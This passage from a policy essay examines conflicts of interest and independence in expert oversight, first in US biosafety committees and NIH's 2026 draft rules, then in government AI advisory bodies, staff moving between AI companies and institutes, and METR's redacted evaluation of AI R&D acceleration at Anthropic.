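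In 1981 Cambridge extended its rules to private companies. The law did not drive the industry away, and the city later became one of the world's largest centers of biotechnology. Companies may have liked knowing what the city would require of them.

### Local biosafety committees

Since NIH ended national review, institutional biosafety committees have been the only bodies that review most genetic engineering experiments in the United States. Universities and other institutions run these committees themselves. Each committee must have at least five members, including two outsiders who represent the community, according to a rule quoted on the University of Kansas Medical Center's website.

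Hammond claimed that institutions quickly learned to fill the outside seats with compliant people. He wrote that retired bioscience professors from the same institution, who are unlikely to challenge colleagues still at work, are "perhaps the most frequently appointed" outside members, but he gave no figures.

Appointments like these would be hard to reconcile with NIH's older guidance. NIH's *Frequently Asked Questions Concerning IBCs* suggested local teachers, estate agents, church members and public health officials as outside members, whom it described as people with no relationship to the institution except their work on the committee. Even an adjunct professor whose salary came from elsewhere counted as an insider. A retired professor who keeps an emeritus title and an office surely has a relationship too, but the guidance did not mention retired staff and left doubtful cases to the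 institution's judgment.

Anyone can now check Hammond's claim against the published rosters and minutes. A researcher could draw 200 committees at random, look up the outside members and count how many used to work for the institution. Recording attendance as well would make the count more useful. At a June 2026 meeting of NIH's own committee, two of the nine members present were outsiders (NIH, 2026).

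As a rough illustration using the invented voters from earlier sections, suppose nine members vote on a proposal that is too dangerous to approve. Each insider approves it with probability 0.55 and each true outsider with probability 0.35.

| Committee | Approves a too-dangerous proposal |
|---|---|
| Nine insiders | 62% |
| Seven insiders and two outsiders | 51% |
| Seven insiders and two retired professors who vote like insiders | 62% |

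Two real outsiders make a modest difference, which disappears if retired colleagues fill their seats. The calculation leaves out the effect of an outsider asking an awkward question before the vote, which may matter more on a small committee where most decisions are probably unanimous.

### The August 2026 draft

In August 2026 NIH published a draft policy to replace the rules that date from 1976. It took comments until 19 October, and the policy would apply six months after NIH publishes a final version, according to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026). CITI Program (2026), a company that trains research staff, reports that the draft keeps the minimum of two outside members. The table draws on CITI Program's account and NIH's comparison of the two sets of rules.

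| | Current rules | Draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside members | At least two | At least two |
| Research covered | Work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material | Most biomedical laboratory work with biohazards, including unmodified microbes that cause human disease |
| Approval by one member or a few | Not allowed | Allowed for listed types of lower-risk work |
| Lowering the precautions for a project | NIH must approve | NIH approves first requests for the more dangerous microbes, and the local committee decides the rest |
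| Reports of accidents | Available through freedom of information requests | Posted on the institution's website |

The draft would therefore give outside members more research to oversee but fewer votes on the lower-risk projects. One member alone could approve work such as experiments with unmodified microbes from the second of four risk groups, which can make people ill but rarely cause serious disease. Single-member approval would save time for busy committees, and the reviewer could refer a project to the full committee. But the reviewer would probably be an insider, since insiders have the technical training, and the outside members would learn of the approval only afterward, from a list.

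Outside members could also be absent for the more serious decisions. In a draft template for committee minutes, NIH (2026) recommends, but does not require, that at least one outside member be present for a meeting to go ahead. An institution could set its own threshold and approve a high-risk project with both outside members absent. Readers could at least learn this from the minutes, which must list who attended, mark the outside members and leave every name visible. The minutes must also name anyone with a conflict of interest on each project. But they record votes only as totals and need not attribute remarks, so a reader could not tell whether the outside members had objected. If NIH required separate totals for insiders and outsiders, researchers could test whether the two groups vote differently, which nobody can do with the NSABB's records.

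Biosafety Now, the campaign group that Bryce Nickels co-founded, met NIH officials in January 2026 while they were preparing the draft. According to NIH's (2026) summary, the group's representatives asked for public involvement as a cornerstone of the policy, for rules written into law, and for NIH to review more projects itself. The draft partly meets the last request by requiring NIH's approval, as well as the local committee's, for certain work with new microbes not yet assigned to a risk group. The policy would remain a condition of NIH funding instead of a law. The panels that the July 2026 policy requires for potential gain-of-function research still don't need outside members.

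More review by NIH would weaken the influence of a researcher's colleagues but increase the funder's conflict of interest. Hammond wanted to avoid both problems by giving the job of review to an independent federal agency, as Congress did for nuclear safety. The draft would instead create a national center to collect and analyze reports of laboratory accidents and near misses. NIH promises not to use voluntary reports to punish anyone unless the accident infected a worker or released something into the environment.

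Aviation has a similar system for near misses, and its history suggests that the choice of agency to run it matters. When the FAA began collecting confidential reports in 1975, pilots hesitated to admit mistakes to the agency that could take away their licenses. Since 1976, NASA, which has no power over pilots, has received the reports and removed the names. Laboratory heads may also hesitate to admit mistakes to NIH, which pays for their work.

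## Who advises governments on the hazards of AI

Most people who have worked on the newest AI systems are current or recent employees of a few companies, and governments have recruited advisers from this group since at least 2023. The hazards in dispute include AI that helps someone make a weapon and AI that acts against its operators' wishes. NIH can set terms for the laboratories it funds, but the companies that build the most capable AI systems pay for their own research, and most governments need permission to examine it.

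### The homeland security board

In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security named 22 people to an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board. They were to advise the department and the companies that run power grids, pipelines and airlines on using AI safely. Thirteen of the 22 led companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Three held public office, and six came from universities, research institutes and nonprofit groups. Alejandro Mayorkas, the secretary at the time, deliberately left out social media companies.

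Ten of the 13 companies sold AI models, chips, software or computing equipment, and they made up just under half of the board. The other three were an airline, an oil company and a defense contractor. Two of the nonprofit and university members, Rumman Chowdhury and Fei-Fei Li, were AI researchers, which brought the number of members from the field to 12, a majority.

In November 2024 the department published a framework, written with the board, that set out voluntary responsibilities for AI developers, cloud providers and infrastructure operators. These were more lenient than binding rules, but the department had no general power to regulate AI developers, so a board without any company chiefs would probably have produced a voluntary framework too. The next administration ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees in January 2025, before the board had done enough for anyone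 to judge it.

### Bodies at work in late 2026

| Body | Task | Who chooses the people | Rule on interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests AI models and informs ministers | The government | Civil service rules for staff |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Tests models under voluntary agreements | The Commerce Department | Federal ethics rules for staff |
| The US center's consortium | Helps develop tests and guidance | Organizations apply to join | Members sign a research agreement |
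| EU scientific panel | Advises and alerts the EU's AI Office | The European Commission | Independence from all AI providers, and public declarations |
| UN scientific panel | Assesses the evidence every year | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests |
| International AI Safety Report | Summarizes research on AI risks | The chair recruits writers, and governments nominate advisers | The report lists contributors' affiliations |

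The AI Security Institute is a British government research organization with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its directors in late 2026 did not come from companies that build AI models. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported in August that Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur and longtime government adviser, was replacing Adam Beaumont, who returned to the intelligence agency GCHQ. Nate Burnikell, who had spent a decade in government departments, became chief strategy officer. The institute has access to the top of government, and de Zoete and Burnikell wrote directly to the prime minister in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

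The institute also has an advisory board. In 2023, when the institute was still a task force, BusinessCloud reported that the first board had seven members: two AI researchers, three national security officials, a doctor and a technology investor. None of them worked for an AI developer at the time.

The US center, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was called the AI Safety Institute until the Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025. Its consortium started in February 2024 with more than 200 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, as well as universities, state governments and advocacy groups. Members take part as organizations, much like the representatives on federal advisory committees, so the center does not screen individuals for conflicts of interest. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that NIST had sent members a revised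 agreement that dropped references to AI safety and fairness and asked for work on reducing "ideological bias".

The European Union has the strictest membership rule. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can appoint up to 60 experts to a scientific panel that advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the most capable models. Every expert must be independent of all providers of AI systems and make a public declaration of interests. This excludes a Google employee, but whether it excludes a professor whose laboratory depends on Google grants is up to how the Commission interprets "independent". The panel can send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a risk across the Union. Companies give their views through a separate advisory forum, alongside start-ups, universities and civil society groups.

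Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Britain chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, as chair, and about 100 experts contributed. About 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated an advisory panel that comments on drafts. The writers decide on the content and do not recommend policies. The published affiliations show each contributor's employer but not their grants or shareholdings.

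### The UN panel by employer

The General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries had applied, according to the UN's *FAQ*. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that three UN bodies had reviewed the candidates and that members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No country may have more than two members. The panel assesses evidence but cannot set rules or prescribe policy.

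The UN's *Panel Members* page gives short biographies, which allow a count by main employer:

| Main employer | Members |
|---|---|
| University or university-linked institute | 26 |
| Company | 7 |
| Public research laboratory or program | 3 |
| Health nonprofit or news organization | 2 |
| No employer given | 2 |

The seven companies are Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce, the Russian bank Sberbank, the Spanish firm Multiverse Computing and the small firm CoastGIS. Among the other members, three at universities helped found private firms, and Jian Wang, who now directs a Chinese laboratory, founded Alibaba's cloud computing arm.

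Most of the panel's 40 members do or manage AI research, so people in the field hold a majority by almost any definition. But only three members work for companies that build the largest models, and Microsoft's member leads its charitable AI laboratory in Kenya. No member works for OpenAI or Anthropic. The panel therefore has many members who know AI well but almost none with firsthand knowledge of the leading companies' unreleased work.

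Some concerns about conflicts of interest involve members' ties to their governments. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reported that Ukraine raised a potential conflict of interest over Russia's nominee. Andrei Neznamov, the Russian member, works for the state-controlled bank Sberbank and chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics.

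The UN's disclosure rule is broader than the American ones because it covers professional and personal interests as well as financial ones. But the panel had published none of its members' declarations by July 2026, when Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticised the omission in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. The panel had named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money came from technology) but not the amounts or conditions. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database. Tucker and colleagues also asked whether governments could edit the panel's reports, as they do the climate panel's summaries. The UN says the panel's findings are not subject to its review or approval.

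### The same experts in several places

Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, chairs the International AI Safety Report and sits on the UK institute's advisory board. Kahl (2026) adds in *One Expert, Many Seats* that in April 2025 the British government gave notice of a £720,000 contract, without competition, for Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded. The first reason it gave was his role as chair of the report. Bengio also joined the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a funding program that supports a project he leads. Kahl objects that officials may manage each role properly without anyone checking how the roles fit together.

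METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, says on its home page that it belongs to the US consortium, is partnering with the UK institute and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. It has also run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

None of this is improper on its face, and governments have good reasons to want these people. But a minister who hears the same warning from the UN panel, the international report and the UK institute may count it as three opinions, even though they overlap heavily. If Bengio or METR is wrong about something, several governments could make the same mistake at once.

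### From company to government and back

The technical leaders of the UK institute mostly came from the companies whose models it tests. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had led the governance team at OpenAI. In September 2026 the government made her vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to its AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

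The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), reprinted from *The New York Times*, describes the kind of work these advisers oversee. Four experts tried to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax, and when it refused, they attacked it with a custom algorithm. People who have built such systems are likely to be good at this kind of testing.

People also move the other way. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Two of the seven members of Britain's 2023 advisory board have also moved since. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher whose nonprofit gave rise to METR, joined the US institute in 2024, and Matt Clifford, an investor, joined Anthropic in 2026.

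Clifford's move caused the most trouble because he was still chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, much of it involving AI. According to a letter to Parliament from McDonald (2026), the British science minister, officials learned of the job on 31 July and agreed in August that Clifford could stay as chair if he recused himself from decisions that could benefit Anthropic. The public learned of it on 2 September. Two days later the chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (2026), Chi Onwurah, called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest". On 6 September Clifford decided to resign. According to Stan (2026), in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, the safeguards lasted five days.

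He stayed on until 6 November under tighter terms. ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic, and it had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was using the safeguards. Onwurah had asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal. McDonald named none in his reply, but he told officials to review the process.

The government was stricter with Ian Hogarth, the investor who chairs the institute. When he took the job in 2023, it announced that he would sell his holdings in companies that build large AI models. A sale removes a financial conflict of interest permanently, without relying on him to recuse himself at every meeting.

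These moves are weak evidence of lenient testing. Someone who leaves OpenAI for a civil service salary may be unusually worried about AI, as Kate Adamala was about mirror cells. The prospect of a future job is a more plausible source of leniency, since people don't want to offend a likely employer. The institute could test for either effect by recording which staff worked on each assessment. Researchers could then compare how many faults people found in models from their former or later employers with how many their colleagues found in the same models, as others have done with drug advisers' votes.

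### Two opposite charges

In virology, critics expect the field's interests to lower its estimates of danger. In AI, such interests could raise or lower the estimates, because some people earn their living building the systems and others warning about them. The surveys of AI specialists also gave mixed results, depending on which specialists the researchers recruited.

Critics say that advisers who work for AI companies soften the rules. These advisers have an obvious motive, and drug advisers with ties to a single company do tend to favour that company. Byrne (2026), who chairs the Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic on 4 December 2026 that he was concerned AI companies "are prioritising competition with their peers over public safety". But none of the bodies described here has published votes by member, so nobody can measure any such bias among their members.

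One version of the opposite charge is that researchers who fear catastrophe make it too prominent. Tucker and colleagues noted that the UN panel's first report emphasized frontier AI and catastrophic risk and gave less attention to the harms and inequalities of existing systems. They wrote that these priorities "mirror the research agendas of some of the Panel's most prominent members". They did not doubt those members' integrity, but asked the panel to explain how it had ranked its subjects.

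Tucker and colleagues also have a professional stake, since they work at a laboratory that studies AI's social effects and policy, and a report along the lines they prefer would favor their own subject. Virginia Dignum also sat on the earlier UN body that proposed the panel. Readers can't tell whether the emphasis Tucker and colleagues dislike reflects the evidence or the influence of a few famous members over the other 30 or so, because the report presents a broad consensus and notes only that "no member endorses every point".

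The second version is that AI companies benefit from their own warnings, because strict rules burden their rivals. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. Critics had made a similar complaint in 2023, when Altman proposed that the government license the most powerful models. A large company can afford a license more easily than a start-up can.

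A proposed rule is better judged by its likely effects than by its sponsor's motives. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has proposed a legal speed limit on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help to build their successors, according to a letter from White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland. Whether the limit would favor Anthropic depends on its details. A limit that stopped only the fastest company would hurt Anthropic more than its rivals whenever Anthropic was ahead, while one that slowed everyone equally would protect whichever company was leading when it began.

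Warning about a hazard can also hurt a company's business. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable two of its models worldwide, and they stayed off for 18 days. Tucker and colleagues cited this as the kind of discretionary intervention that the panel's emphasis on frontier AI might encourage. Anthropic had spent years asking governments to take the dangers of AI seriously, so the episode is some evidence against the theory that the warnings are only a commercial tactic.

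### Evidence that the companies hold

Outside advisers, whatever their views, need facts that only the companies have, such as what an unreleased model can do and how much it is speeding up work on the next one. In Britain, companies can choose whether to give access. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the UK institute for testing.

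In the same period Anthropic was giving METR unusually deep access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) described the aim as closing the gap between what a company and outsiders understand about the company's systems. It stated that evaluators need expertise and independence, which includes holding no shares in the company. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and with Accenture, a consultancy whose independence is hard to judge because it had announced a multi-year business partnership with Anthropic in December 2025.

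METR's staff had access to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) put the effort at about two and a half full-time people, who held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

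Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were aimed at "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on the removed material, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

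The surviving numbers show how much this matters. METR's main public measure is a score that combines many benchmark tests:

| Analysis of the benchmark scores | Rate of improvement since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| All developers' models included | 1.4 times |

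A skeptic with only these figures could conclude that little had changed. METR's overall estimate of "about twice" was also uncertain. It would not have been surprised by a true rate of 1.3 or 3 times, and some of its team disagreed. But the estimate rested partly on evidence that readers can't see. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes METR's admission that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

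METR's access let it check what Anthropic had told the public. The company's August risk report said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, though the company might plausibly exceed two overall. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

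In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold that Anthropic had set for itself. METR therefore judged that the August report understated the acceleration. The gap between "just below two" and "roughly two" is small, but Anthropic's staff chose the more comfortable wording for a figure near an important threshold. Critics of the NSABB would expect even honest people to do this when judging their own work.

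Like the August report, the February risk report drew criticism. METR (2026) reviewed it in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and badly framed questions.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has few staff, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its people have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges noted that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would have to stand aside.

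METR contradicted the company's public wording within three months, which suggests that those ties did not make it lenient. Some evidence also counts against the opposite suspicion, that people who worry about AI will always find alarming speed. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the METR team had not expected a substantial acceleration. According to White, Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions, but a finding of rapid progress also makes a company that sells AI look good, so its agreement is weaker evidence than an admission against its own interest would be.

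### Separation when few people qualify

The shortage of independent experts, which defenders of company seats on AI panels often cite, seems to depend on the panel's job. The UN chose 40 people from more than 2,600 applicants, so it could have replaced its seven company employees and still had many candidates to choose from. An independent panel like the EU's is therefore feasible for summarizing published research. Independent experts are scarce for testing unreleased models, because people mostly learn the necessary skills at the companies.

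For that work, a waiting period like the European Food Safety Authority's would exclude valuable expertise. Leung and Irving both joined the British effort soon after leaving AI companies, and a two-year wait would have kept them out while it was being set up. The institute would lose less expertise by having recruits sell their shares on arrival, as Hogarth agreed to do. A restriction on departing staff would also help, such as a one-year wait before anyone who had tested a company's models could work for that company, though it might deter recruits who can earn far more in industry.

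Secrecy needs a different remedy. Like the bird-flu methods that the NSABB once wanted to share only with selected people, the withheld METR evidence could help others do what worries the advisers. Byrne asked Anthropic for the full METR report, and White refused on 4 December, while accepting that the cuts make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne replied the same day, seeking similarly limited sharing for Parliament through a confidential copy by 11 December. In the United States, Mowshowitz has backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

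Members of Parliament could keep the evidence secret but would struggle to judge it. The UK institute's staff could do both, but many of them used to work for Anthropic's competitors and may do so again. This movement of staff gives the institute its expertise, but it also gives a company a respectable reason to keep secrets from the institute. Banning staff from joining a rival for a year or two after they read such material would remove much of that excuse.

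The EU has gone furthest toward taking decisions about access away from companies. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, and the scientific panel can ask it to do so. The Commission can also appoint outside experts, including panel members, to evaluate a model. Gyges's objection that a company can dismiss its evaluators would not apply in the EU. But officials also have to be willing to use these powers. The US nuclear regulator has long had similar ones and still gave way to the owner of the Davis-Besse plant.

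Anthropic chose METR as an evaluator, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back has some reason to soften its criticism. A government could instead assign evaluators from an approved list and pay them from a fund that all the companies contribute to, similar to the pooled funding Tucker and colleagues want for the UN panel.

A government could assign two teams to the same evidence. Suppose, hypothetically, that each team spots a misleading claim 60% of the time. If the teams were fully independent, at least one would spot it 84% of the time, because both would miss it only 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). If they share friends, offices and assumptions, so that half the time they succeed or fail together, the figure drops to 72%. A second team therefore helps most if it comes from elsewhere, such as a national laboratory or an accident investigation agency, even if its members know less about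 AI at first.
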